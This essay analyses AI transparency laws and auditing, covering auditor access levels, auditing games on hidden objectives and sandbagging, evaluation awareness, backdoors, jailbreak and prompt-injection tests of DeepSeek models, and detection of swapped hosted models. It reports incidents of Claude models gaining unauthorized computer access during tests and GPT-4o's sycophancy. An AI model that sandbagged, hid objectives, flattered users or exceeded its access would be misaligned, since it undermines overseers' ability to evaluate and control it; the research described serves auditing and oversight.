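The complaint is strongest when the software affects only the people who run it. If a programmer alters a text editor at home, or a small firm adapts its accounting program, outsiders are not harmed when the changes stay private. They might benefit from seeing the changes, but the foundation did not think that justified forced disclosure. A large developer's internal model can harm people who never agreed to the risk, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so the developer's privacy claim is closer to that of a chemical plant that wants to keep its safety records secret because it has not yet sold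 any chemicals.

The right to privacy should depend on whether the software could seriously harm outsiders, not on the size of the company using it. A big company using a modified accounting program should therefore have that right too. A compute threshold is a rough way of judging the potential for harm. Senate Bill 53 applies only to companies that train a frontier model themselves, so neither a hobbyist nor a hospital that adapts a downloaded model for its own staff is a frontier developer.

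Confidential reporting answers part of the remaining objection. Charnock and colleagues warn that reports could show competitors where in its training process a company uses AI, and could help a misaligned model evade its safeguards. They suggest that developers publish short summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside auditors. For instance, the public might learn that a company uses AI to generate training data, while the regulator learns which models the company trains on that data.

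They want developers to disclose how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make a model deceive its monitors. Developers would also report scores on tests of AI research ability after each major internal update, or every 90 days if that came sooner. These are facts about how a company uses a model, so even someone who had the weights could not discover them.

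Charnock and colleagues would apply this duty to any model used for sensitive work inside a company, even if customers can use it too. This avoids the gap left by definitions that cover only models reserved for staff. A company might sell a model with filters and give its researchers the same model without them, and readers would learn little about the unfiltered version from a report on the filtered one.

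Confidentiality would not satisfy someone who objects to telling anyone at all. The Free Software Foundation had also objected to having to notify Apple of changes, but Apple was a private company with its own interest in the code, whereas a public authority can have a legal duty to keep secrets and a mandate to protect the people at risk.

The greater problem with confidential reports is that outsiders cannot tell whether the authority has read them carefully or acted on them. California's summaries contain little that officials can test, even in private. The state could keep the reports confidential but publish how many it received, whether it examined the underlying evidence and how often it asked a developer to make changes.

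### Whether duties at release keep models inside

A duty that begins at release could give a company a reason to delay release. Kwon and Casper warn that if regulators concentrate on models offered to outsiders, companies may keep their most capable systems in-house, where oversight is weakest. Their argument is about incentives, and they have no data on whether this has happened.

A company's incentive to hold a model back depends on how much the duty costs. Suppose a new model would bring in $90 million a month in sales, or about $3 million a day. A transparency report that cost $1.5 million to prepare would use up half a day's sales, which would give the company little reason to delay release. A compulsory four-month test before release would delay $360 million in sales. If the law let staff use the model in the meantime, a company that gained enough from faster research might decide not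 to release it at all.

There is no good evidence yet that companies are withholding models to avoid regulation, though they may not admit to doing so. OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for six months, before any of these laws existed. Mills's sources attributed the debate over withholding newer models to safety fears and did not give disclosure laws as a reason. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei confirmed Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Anthropic linked a delay in training to security work.

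California could collect better evidence by asking developers to report in their confidential summaries the date staff began using each model. Officials could then see whether the time between that date and release grew as duties at release became heavier.

Duties on internal use would weaken the incentive to keep a model internal to avoid disclosure. But they might also encourage companies to describe ordinary use as "research" or "testing". Kwon and Casper suggest making the duties depend on what the model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems. Officials would find this hard to verify. A threshold based on the total computation a company uses to run a model would be easier to check, but it might cover harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

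A company can also profit from a model without releasing it. Mills reports that some people expect the strongest models to stay inside companies, with outsiders getting access through products for business, science or mathematics. A product that passed customers' requests to the model would still count as deployment in California. But if the company sold only finished work, such as a drug design its staff had produced with the model, it could probably argue that no third party had used the model and that it did not have to publish a report.

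## What outsiders can find out at each level of access

Some of the facts that matter most are in a company's internal records, which neither an API nor a download provides. The evidence only partly supports the belief, held by people who favour structured access, that examiners can learn enough about a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers. People who favour lighter duties for released weights believe that outsiders with a copy can find most of the problems themselves, and this too is only partly supported.

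### Five levels of access

Black-box access is enough to measure a model's skills, see which dangerous requests it refuses, and try *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around the refusals.

Querying a model is a poor way to find rare faults. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one ordinary conversation out of 100,000. An examiner who tried 10,000 conversations would have less than a 10% chance of seeing the fault, and would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance. At one cent per conversation, that would cost $3,000, which many examiners could afford. But ordinary prompts might never reveal a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

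An examiner who can also fine-tune the model can find out how easily someone could remove its safety training and what the model could do afterwards. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that the model does not show when prompted. Some developers sell fine-tuning through an API, but they may screen customers' training data and reject the harmful examples that a tampering test needs.

White-box access lets an examiner calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the answer, and so search systematically for prompts that defeat the safeguards. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks can outperform the best black-box ones. An attack developed on one model sometimes works on another, even an unrelated one, so researchers can use released weights to look for weaknesses in hosted models. They can also look for patterns associated with deception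 in a model's activations.

An examiner with the training data and code can look for material planted to corrupt the model, and can check whether the model did well on a test because the questions were in its training data. Downloading the weights does not provide the data. As of October 2026, Zingg and colleagues listed no notable model whose developer had published the data but kept the weights closed.

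The deepest examinations also use internal documents, logs and staff interviews. These can show how well a company monitors its models, what went wrong during testing and how the company responded.

| Level of access | What an examiner can test | Does an ordinary API provide it? | Do released weights provide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Skills, refusals and jailbreaks | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Abilities after tampering | Sometimes, with limits | Yes |
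| White-box access | Systematic attacks and internal activity | No | Yes |
| Training data and code | Planted material and leaked test questions | No | Only if the developer publishes them too |
| Internal documents, logs and staff | Monitoring, past incidents and decisions | No | No |

### Whether queries are enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made an early and detailed case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, most audits of leading models relied on queries. Casper and colleagues argued that white-box access allows stronger attacks, more thorough study of how a model works, and fine-tuning. They used "outside-the-box" access to mean access to information about how a company trained and deployed a model, including its code, data and internal test results. This access lets auditors examine the development process and decide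 where to look for faults.

They also wanted auditors to state their level of access. If an auditor reports finding no backdoor, readers need to know whether the auditor searched the training data or only sent a few thousand prompts.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Queries give concrete evidence about the system being audited, work on any kind of model, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. Documents alone can't provide this evidence, because a developer may describe a safeguard that does not work. The two papers are compatible, since queries can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

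*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also holds that query results show how a system would behave in practice. This is less certain for recent models, which sometimes recognize that they are being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and may behave differently as a result. White-box access may help examiners detect this awareness. But queries still show what a customer would receive, including the effect of any filters on the developer's servers, which someone who examines only the weights can't see.

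### Searching for planted faults

To compare levels of access, researchers need a model with a fault they already know about. In an *auditing game*, one group trains a fault into a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a game of this kind at Anthropic and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases. It also exploited biases that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly.

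Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data. They searched the data, studied the model's activations and tried to provoke revealing answers, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send queries and did not find it.

The result is only weak evidence that deeper access helps. If access had made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the team that could only query the model. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so the result does not show which mattered more. Someone who downloads a typical open-weight model has the weights but not the data, and no team worked under that condition.

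In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners studied *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing badly on a test. A red team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and a blue team tried to identify them. The blue team could query the models, inspect their activations and train them further, but could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the normal ones. Queries failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model.

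Another promising method was to train the model on a single correct example of the task, which consistently restored a sandbagging model's full ability. But the same training sometimes improved normal models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The game's results cannot provide a dependable detection rate, because it involved only one blue team and at most ten models, and the researchers tried the most promising techniques after they knew which models were sandbagging.

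Bringing out a model's ability may be enough for an evaluation duty. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can help build a weapon does not need to prove that the model had been underperforming. But examiners must be able to train the model, which only some developers allow through an API, and with limits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, gave more encouraging results for queries. It used 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country. The models did not admit to these behaviours when asked. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools for inspecting a model's internal activity sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that used other models to produce varied prompts.

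The agent may have lacked the skill to use the white-box tools well, since some tools that worked on their own did not improve its investigations. Models trained on documents describing a planted behaviour were also easier to catch than models trained on examples of it. How well an auditing method appears to work can therefore depend on how the test models were trained.

### Planted and natural faults

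Planted faults may be unusually easy to find with white-box access. Researchers often create them by fine-tuning a finished model on a small, specialized dataset. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models' activations before and after such training. The differences revealed the subject of the training even when the models were processing unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened these traces. A fault that developed gradually during a long training run might leave no comparable trace, and outsiders might not have an earlier version of the model to compare.

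In other ways, planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones. Researchers who plant a fault often train the model to conceal it, whereas outside testers noticed the excessive flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o, a natural fault, without seeing its weights.

Auditing games also differ from real audits in that players know somebody may have planted a fault, and the organizers can tell them whether they have found it. Someone examining a real model does not know how many faults it has, so finding one is little evidence of how many remain. The games are better evidence of which methods miss known faults than of how safe a model is after it passes an audit.

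### Tests of DeepSeek's models

Examiners have learned a lot about released models just by querying them. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Within two weeks, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tested it with an automated jailbreaking method and 50 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a standard test. R1 did not block any of them.

In September 2025, the US government's AI testing centre published a broader evaluation that compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 sets of tests. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. The centre also tested AI agents by putting malicious instructions in the material they were working on. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents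 built on the leading American models.

These tests measured how the models responded to prompts, so examiners could have run similar ones through an API. But the released weights let them run the models on their own servers, where DeepSeek could not watch the tests, close their accounts or change the model halfway through. The testing centre belongs to a government that wants American companies to lead in AI, but anyone who distrusts its findings can test the same weights.

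The government also tested R1-0528 after DeepSeek had released it, and published its evaluation four months after the release, when nobody could withdraw the copies people had already downloaded. The government could warn businesses not to rely on the model's built-in safeguards, but it couldn't tell them what tests DeepSeek had done or why the company had considered the model ready to release.

### Reading source code and inspecting weights

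People who have a program's source code can check whether it does what the developer says. For example, they can recognize an instruction to send a user's files to a stranger if they find one. They can then compile the code into a working program themselves and compare the result, bit by bit, with the version the developer supplies. This is called a *reproducible build*.

Zingg and colleagues call an AI model "fully transparent" if its developer publishes the weights, the training data and all the training code. They argue that even then, people cannot read through the weights and predict what the model will do, because the weights are billions of numbers with no clear connection to particular behaviours. Examiners can still look for specific weaknesses.

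The training data is readable text, but there is far too much of it for anyone to inspect closely. A few harmful documents can be enough to create a backdoor, and their author can disguise them. Theoretical work shows that someone could build backdoors that are provably undetectable to people with the weights. Practical detection tools catch some corrupted models but often fail when the harmful behaviour has no trigger. If examiners find a harmful document, the developer can say that an outsider put it on a website the company collected data from.

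Users also cannot easily confirm that the published data and code produced the published weights. They would have to train the model again, which few organizations could afford. Current methods for training leading models also involve some randomness, so even an exact repetition would almost certainly produce different weights. A dishonest developer could therefore train a model on one dataset and publish a cleaner one.

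Users can only partly verify how a model was trained. They can repeat a small part of the training as an approximate check. A more exact technique has worked for models with about a billion parameters but is too expensive for leading models. In *attested training*, special hardware produces a signed record of the code, data and resulting weights. Users would have to trust the hardware maker as well as the record, and researchers have so far demonstrated the method only on small models and fine-tuning.

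Reviewers can read some parts of a fully transparent model like ordinary software, including the code that selects and loads the training data. Researchers have found malicious code in files that accompany models on Hugging Face. But much of the training data may come from another AI model whose training is secret, and the new model can inherit undesirable traits from it.

Zingg and colleagues conclude that transparency is a much weaker substitute for trust in the developer with AI models than with software. They compare AI models with software at its best, since programmers also overlook faults in public source code for years. They cite research that found no significant difference in the number or severity of security flaws between open and closed software.

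Their argument is strongest when a developer is dishonest. If a developer honestly overestimated its safeguards, outsiders with the weights could discover the mistake by testing the model, without having to understand every weight or repeat the training.

The comparison with the AGPL is weakest on verification. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent of the licence's "Corresponding Source" is the weights, training data and code, but even people with all three couldn't check the developer's account of how it made the model. A law requiring developers to publish them would expose much more commercial information than a safety report, without giving the public the assurance that source code can provide.

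### What internal records add

Several reviews by METR show what examiners can learn from a company's internal information. In February 2026, METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk that the model's misbehaviour would substantially enable a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, METR thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's tests, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

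METR said it was also more confident because Anthropic had already released the model and people had been using it for weeks without major incidents. Examiners do not have this evidence for a model that only the developer's staff use.

The clearest comparison between public and private evidence came in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

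Testing through an API would not have revealed this, because the monitoring covered Anthropic's internal use of its models. Releasing the weights would not have revealed it either, because a monitoring system is separate from the model it monitors. The examples are still secret, so readers cannot judge how serious the weaknesses were. But the case shows that a company's public report can give a better impression of its safeguards than its internal report does.

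METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say it redacted nothing and its feedback did not change their conclusions.

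Anthropic's public *Risk Report* (2026) gives four grounds for thinking that severe, widespread misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed: the company's experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of those models. An outsider with only the weights could repeat some of the tests, but would need information from the company to check most of the rest of the argument.

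In November, METR examined another part of the same report with much deeper access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Even with extensive private data, METR found that much of the evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

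Better access isn't enough if nobody knows how to measure the risk. Cotra notes that companies report scores on alignment tests, but that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught their models to do well on those tests. An examiner with a company's complete results may be no better able to tell.

Someone with access to the logs can answer narrower questions about what a model has already done. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. The company found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what the models did.

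That search missed some transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff discovered them in August while collecting records to share with METR, and found a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

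Preparing records for METR, an outside examiner, led Anthropic to discover the fourth incident, which its own search had missed. A duty to give examiners access to logs might have the same effect at other companies. This duty would be less useful for released weights, because the developer has no logs from copies that other people run, though it would still have records of its own tests.

### Evidence that would settle the question

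Researchers could find out how much access a duty should require by repeating the auditing games on a larger scale. They would randomly assign teams to queries alone, fine-tuning, weights, or weights and training data, and count false alarms as well as correct findings. If 40% of teams with queries alone and 80% of teams with weights found a fault, researchers would need about 23 teams in each of these groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference under the usual statistical standard. AI agents could make such an experiment much cheaper.

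Some of the models should have natural faults. Developers could supply older models whose problems they had documented privately but never disclosed, so examiners would not know what to look for but organizers could check their findings against the documentation. If teams with queries and fine-tuning did nearly as well as teams with the weights, a law could require only query and fine-tuning access. If access to the training data made most of the difference, releasing the weights would not adequately replace a duty to provide access.

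If the law requires developers to evaluate their models, lawmakers need to know whether developers can do this adequately themselves. Before releasing weights, developers could record with a regulator the highest level of dangerous capability they had elicited. Independent teams could then try to exceed that level over the following year. If they rarely exceeded it by enough to change the release decision, lawmakers could rely more on developers' own tests, but if they often did, outside testing before release would be worth its cost. Regulators could run the same comparison for hosted models by giving independent teams a version without safeguards.

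To test a transparency duty, researchers could give one group of experts a company's public safety report and another group the unredacted version, then ask both to estimate the risk and judge the safeguards. If the two groups closely agreed across many companies, that would suggest that published reports give the public most of what it needs to know. METR found a difference in one case in its October review. If experts who saw the full reports were usually more worried, lawmakers would have good reason to require outside review of the redacted material, whether the developer hosts its model or releases the weights.

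## Whether the hosted model is the model that was tested

A safety report describes a model as it was when the developer tested it. A downloaded copy stays the same unless its holder changes it, but a host can change its service at any time under the same name. The host can replace the weights, or compress them by storing each number less precisely, which makes the model cheaper to run. It can also change its filters or the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

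### Changes that companies later explained

Within a week in April 2025, OpenAI served three configurations of GPT-4o under the same name. According to its unusually detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began sending users an update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the updated model's system prompt to reduce flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

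OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It published a statement on its website late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025), and a fuller account on 2 May. OpenAI described its safety testing in public "system cards" only for "big new launches". But a report on this update might have missed the problem anyway, because OpenAI did not test for excessive flattery before releases.

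A hosted model's output can also get worse without any change to the weights. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its log of an incident that summer, dates the first of several bugs to 5 August. On 9 September, 35 days later, Anthropic published the dates of two bugs and credited user reports with helping to find them. It announced a full technical account on 17 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August.

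In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for about six weeks before the company traced the problems to three changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) gives the dates. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the model's default amount of reasoning because the program seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept erasing the model's record of its own reasoning. On 16 April, it added instructions to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer, which later tests linked to a 3% drop in quality. It had reversed all three by 20 April.

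Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the API was not affected. People using the same weights through the API therefore got normal results, while users of the coding tool got worse ones. Anthropic's internal checks missed all three problems, partly because its staff were using different builds of the program. One user quoted by InfoQ said it felt "deceptive" to change the system prompt after publishing benchmark scores from an older one. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full.

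Some changes are meant to make a service safer. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could pass a single ChatGPT message on a sensitive subject to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reports that the switch was obvious only to users who asked. A safety report on the model a user had chosen would not cover replies from the other model.

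### Late and missing reports

Developers and their critics have also disagreed about which releases need a report. In March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card. It had described the first version as experimental and published a card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. Critics objected that people were using these models before outsiders could read about their risks.

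Under California's Senate Bill 53, a developer whose model is above the law's compute threshold must report on it by the day outsiders can use it, even if the developer calls it experimental. A developer can still say that its model is below the threshold or is only a minor update of one it has already reported on, and outsiders would find either claim hard to check.

### Testing a service from outside

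The companies in these examples explained what had happened. Outsiders can check for unexplained changes by comparing the hosted model's answers with those of a copy they trust.

Suppose an auditor has downloaded a model's weights and wants to know whether a host is running them. The auditor asks both copies to name a colour, ten times each. The auditor's copy answers "blue" nine times and the host's copy four times. This gap could be due to chance, because models choose their words partly at random. To check, the auditor splits the 20 answers at random into two groups of ten, and repeats this thousands of times. About 5.7% of the splits produce a gap at least as large as the original one. If the auditor will accept at most a 5% chance of accusing an honest host, this result is not strong enough to accuse the host.

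If the auditor collected 20 answers from each copy and the proportions stayed the same, at 18 against 8, only about 0.2% of random deals of the answers into two equal groups would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. The auditor could then conclude that the two copies behave differently.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, extended this method to longer answers. They compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and counted the matches. The distance between two services is then:

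distance = average matches within the reference answers + average matches within the host's answers − 2 × average matches between the two sets

If the averages were 30, 32 and 24, the distance would be 30 + 32 − (2 × 24) = 14. Two copies of the same model should have a distance of about zero, and repeated shuffling shows how far above zero it can rise by chance. In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected compression or hidden marks in the text 77% of the time.

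In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each of which was one model offered by one host. Nine companies ran the endpoints, and all served versions of Meta's Llama. Gao and colleagues counted an endpoint as matching Meta's published weights if it ran them at either of two common levels of numerical precision. They set the false-alarm rate at 1%, so they would expect fewer than one false alarm if all 31 endpoints matched. They found that 11 differed from the published weights. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that would affect the answers. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

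Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But the test shows only that answers differ, and the reason may be harmless, such as a host formatting prompts differently. *DiFR* (2025) makes the same point about its own comparison of Llama hosts. Liang also co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says the company did not see the results before publication.

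### Cheating hosts and honest hosts

A host can try to deceive an auditor in several ways. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that programs trained to recognize text from compressed models did no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is does not help much, because the host can use the system prompt to make it give another model's name. The host can also recognize an auditor's standard questions and send only those to the real model, or use a cheaper model for a fraction of requests.

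Newer tests are better at catching such partial substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It allows for settings that shift all the answers together, then counts the answers that are still very surprising. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a host that substituted another model 10% of the time in 13 of 16 tested settings. It wrongly flagged the 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When the company adjusted Gao and colleagues' test to allow for the same honest variation, that test never caught a 10% substitution in the main comparison.

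The new method also failed when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, as served by its developer. In that setting, it never detected a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. This case is realistic because an older release is an obvious replacement and may have weaker safeguards.

Tests meant to detect a swapped or altered model can also wrongly flag honest hosts. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran one model in nine configurations taken from its model card and from common practice. All six existing tests they tried wrongly flagged the honest host in at least one configuration, and three did so every time the host had switched reasoning off. One tampered version, which no longer refused harmful requests, behaved more like the default version than some of the honest configurations did.

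Lu and colleagues therefore make the permitted configurations part of the claim. The auditor collects sample answers from each configuration and accuses the host only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. A developer's safety report could likewise list the configurations it covers, including the compression, reasoning settings and system prompt. Readers would then know what the developer had tested, and auditors could compare the hosted model with it.

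Outsiders have no independent reference copy of a closed model. They can compare its answers today with its answers last month, but they cannot tell whether last month's version was the one the developer tested. An evaluator given access before release could solve this by keeping many recorded answers from the tested version. Releasing a model's weights gives everyone a reference copy, although nobody can make a host use those weights.

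### Hosts of other people's weights

Checking a service for changes has become very cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words, which some APIs return. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a year of hourly checks on one endpoint costs about 14 cents.

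Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. This is partly because most of the endpoints belonged to companies that host such models. But those companies' endpoints also had suspected changes at about four times the rate of those at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure (34 in 31.5 endpoint-years of monitoring, compared with three in 11.3). When the researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. Nobody outside the companies knows what changed, and some of the changes may have been harmless updates to hardware or software.

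Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned the necessary probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It uses prompts where the model is almost evenly split between two next words, because even a tiny change in the weights can change which word it picks. They tried the method on 131 endpoints, at about a thirtieth of the cost of comparable methods.

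Resellers of closed models are a separate problem. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to pass requests to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three popular services, and 11 failed an identity check. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the shadow services. Harmfulness scores were sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high, so a researcher who ran safety tests through these services could have reported that the official model was safer or more harmful than it was. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, also found undisclosed model substitutions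 among ten commercial resellers.

### Which rules reach a host

Senate Bill 53 does not cover a company that only serves someone else's model, because its definitions, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, cover only those who train a frontier model. A host that trains the model further is probably not covered either unless it uses more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations itself, because the law refers to the computing power that "the person has used", even though it counts the original training run towards the model's total.

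Under the EU's AI Act, someone who modifies a model can become a provider, and the suggested threshold is a modification that uses a third of the original training computation. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the guidelines containing this threshold are not legally binding but will guide enforcement. The Act's introductory text limits the new provider's duties to the modification, so the new provider would not have to document the whole model again.

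The AGPL's network duty applies only if the software has been modified, but any modification counts, however small. The table applies all three approaches to someone hosting released weights that took 2×10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The EU's suggested threshold for that model would be about 6.7×10<sup>25</sup> operations.

| What the host does | Covered in California? | A provider in the EU? | Covered by a rule like the AGPL's? |
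|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the weights unchanged | No | No | No |
| Changes the system prompt or filters | No | No | Probably not |
| Compresses the weights | No | No | Yes |
| Removes the safety training with little computation | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Trains the model further with 7×10<sup>25</sup> operations | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

The AGPL's approach fits altered weights best, but it would not cover a host that switched off a filter the developer recommended. Removing the safety training may be the most dangerous change in the table, and the California and EU tests can both fail to cover a host that does this.

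### What a host could reasonably owe

A host does not know how the developer trained or tested a model, so it would make little sense to require a full safety report from every company that serves one. But it knows what it is running, and disclosing that would take little work. It could state the exact version of the weights, any compression or further training, the date of the last change, and, in general terms, its system prompt and filters. It could also link to the developer's safety report and say where its service differs from what the developer tested.

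*Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark that compares hosts, does not penalize a host that openly labels a compressed version of a model, but it flags one that sells noticeably different answers under the same model name without telling customers. A law could likewise let hosts offer cheaper versions as long as customers know what they are buying.

A host that changes the safeguards should have to disclose more, because only the host can test the result. It could run a standard set of dangerous requests before and after the change and publish both refusal rates. A host that removes the safety training altogether should also have to test what the model will now help people do. Open RAIL-M and the Gemma terms make hosts pass on use restrictions, but neither requires such tests.

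These duties would work best for established companies. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals without verifiable identities ran 15 of the 17 shadow services, and that four had shut down by the time they published. A regulator would have trouble serving a notice on such a host, let alone checking its answers.

### When a change needs a new report

Senate Bill 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The law's definitions do not include the phrase, so a developer could measure a modification by how much training it took, how much the model's behaviour changed, or how much the risk changed.

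Requiring a new report when a model's risks change best fits the purpose of the law. A developer would owe one when a change to the model made a statement about risks or safeguards in the old report materially wrong. The amount of additional training is a poor test because someone can remove a model's safeguards with very little training. A test based on changes in behaviour is too broad, since a friendlier tone changes almost every answer without making the model any better at designing weapons.

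Suppose a developer reports that its service blocks 99% of requests for help with weapons. Customers complain that the filter also blocks innocent chemistry questions, so the developer relaxes it. The service now blocks 95%, and five times as many dangerous requests get through. The weights have not changed, so the developer can argue that it has not modified the model and owes no new report. A rule based on the report's claims would require one, because the 99% figure is no longer true.

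Developers should compare each new version with the version they last reported on. If they compared it only with the previous version, the blocking rate could fall from 99% to 94% over five updates without any single drop of one percentage point looking substantial.

Hosted models change too often for every change to need a full report. A developer could keep a dated public log of all changes to the weights, system prompt and filters, and repeat the relevant safety tests when a change might weaken a safeguard or add a dangerous ability. It would publish a new report only if the results were materially worse. The developer could record in the log that a filter had changed without revealing to attackers what it blocks.

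The rule should also let a developer fix a dangerous fault first and explain the change afterwards. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night, two days before it published a statement on its website. A duty to publish the explanation first would have kept the flattering version in use longer.

None of the Claude incidents would clearly have required a new report under Senate Bill 53, even if the law had applied to those models, because Anthropic had not changed the weights. The GPT-4o update is a closer case, since OpenAI had trained the model further, but excessive flattery is far from the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A public log would have covered the deliberate changes, but it would have covered the bugs only after Anthropic found them, so outside monitoring would still be useful.

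### Proof of what a server is running

A host could also prove which model it is using. The developer would publish a *hash*, a short code computed from the weights it had tested, which changes if anyone alters them. The host's server would then show users that it was running weights with the same hash. This would work for closed models too, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from a hash.

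A host could use a cryptographic proof to show that a particular model produced a particular answer. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) note that one such system takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a chatbot. A faster method exists, but it also needs the host's cooperation. Trusted hardware can instead produce a signed record of the software it has loaded. Cai and colleagues think this is more practical than cryptographic proof, though hosts would have to adopt suitable equipment and users would have to trust its maker.

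Compressing a model changes its hash, so users would need to confirm that the compressed file came from the tested weights, ideally by compressing those weights themselves and comparing the results. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) tried this with a small Qwen model with 335 blocks of numbers. On one type of computer, only 140 blocks matched when the researchers used only the information on the model card. All 335 matched once they also knew one software setting and the precision used for each block. Publishers could easily disclose both, but the model cards gave neither.

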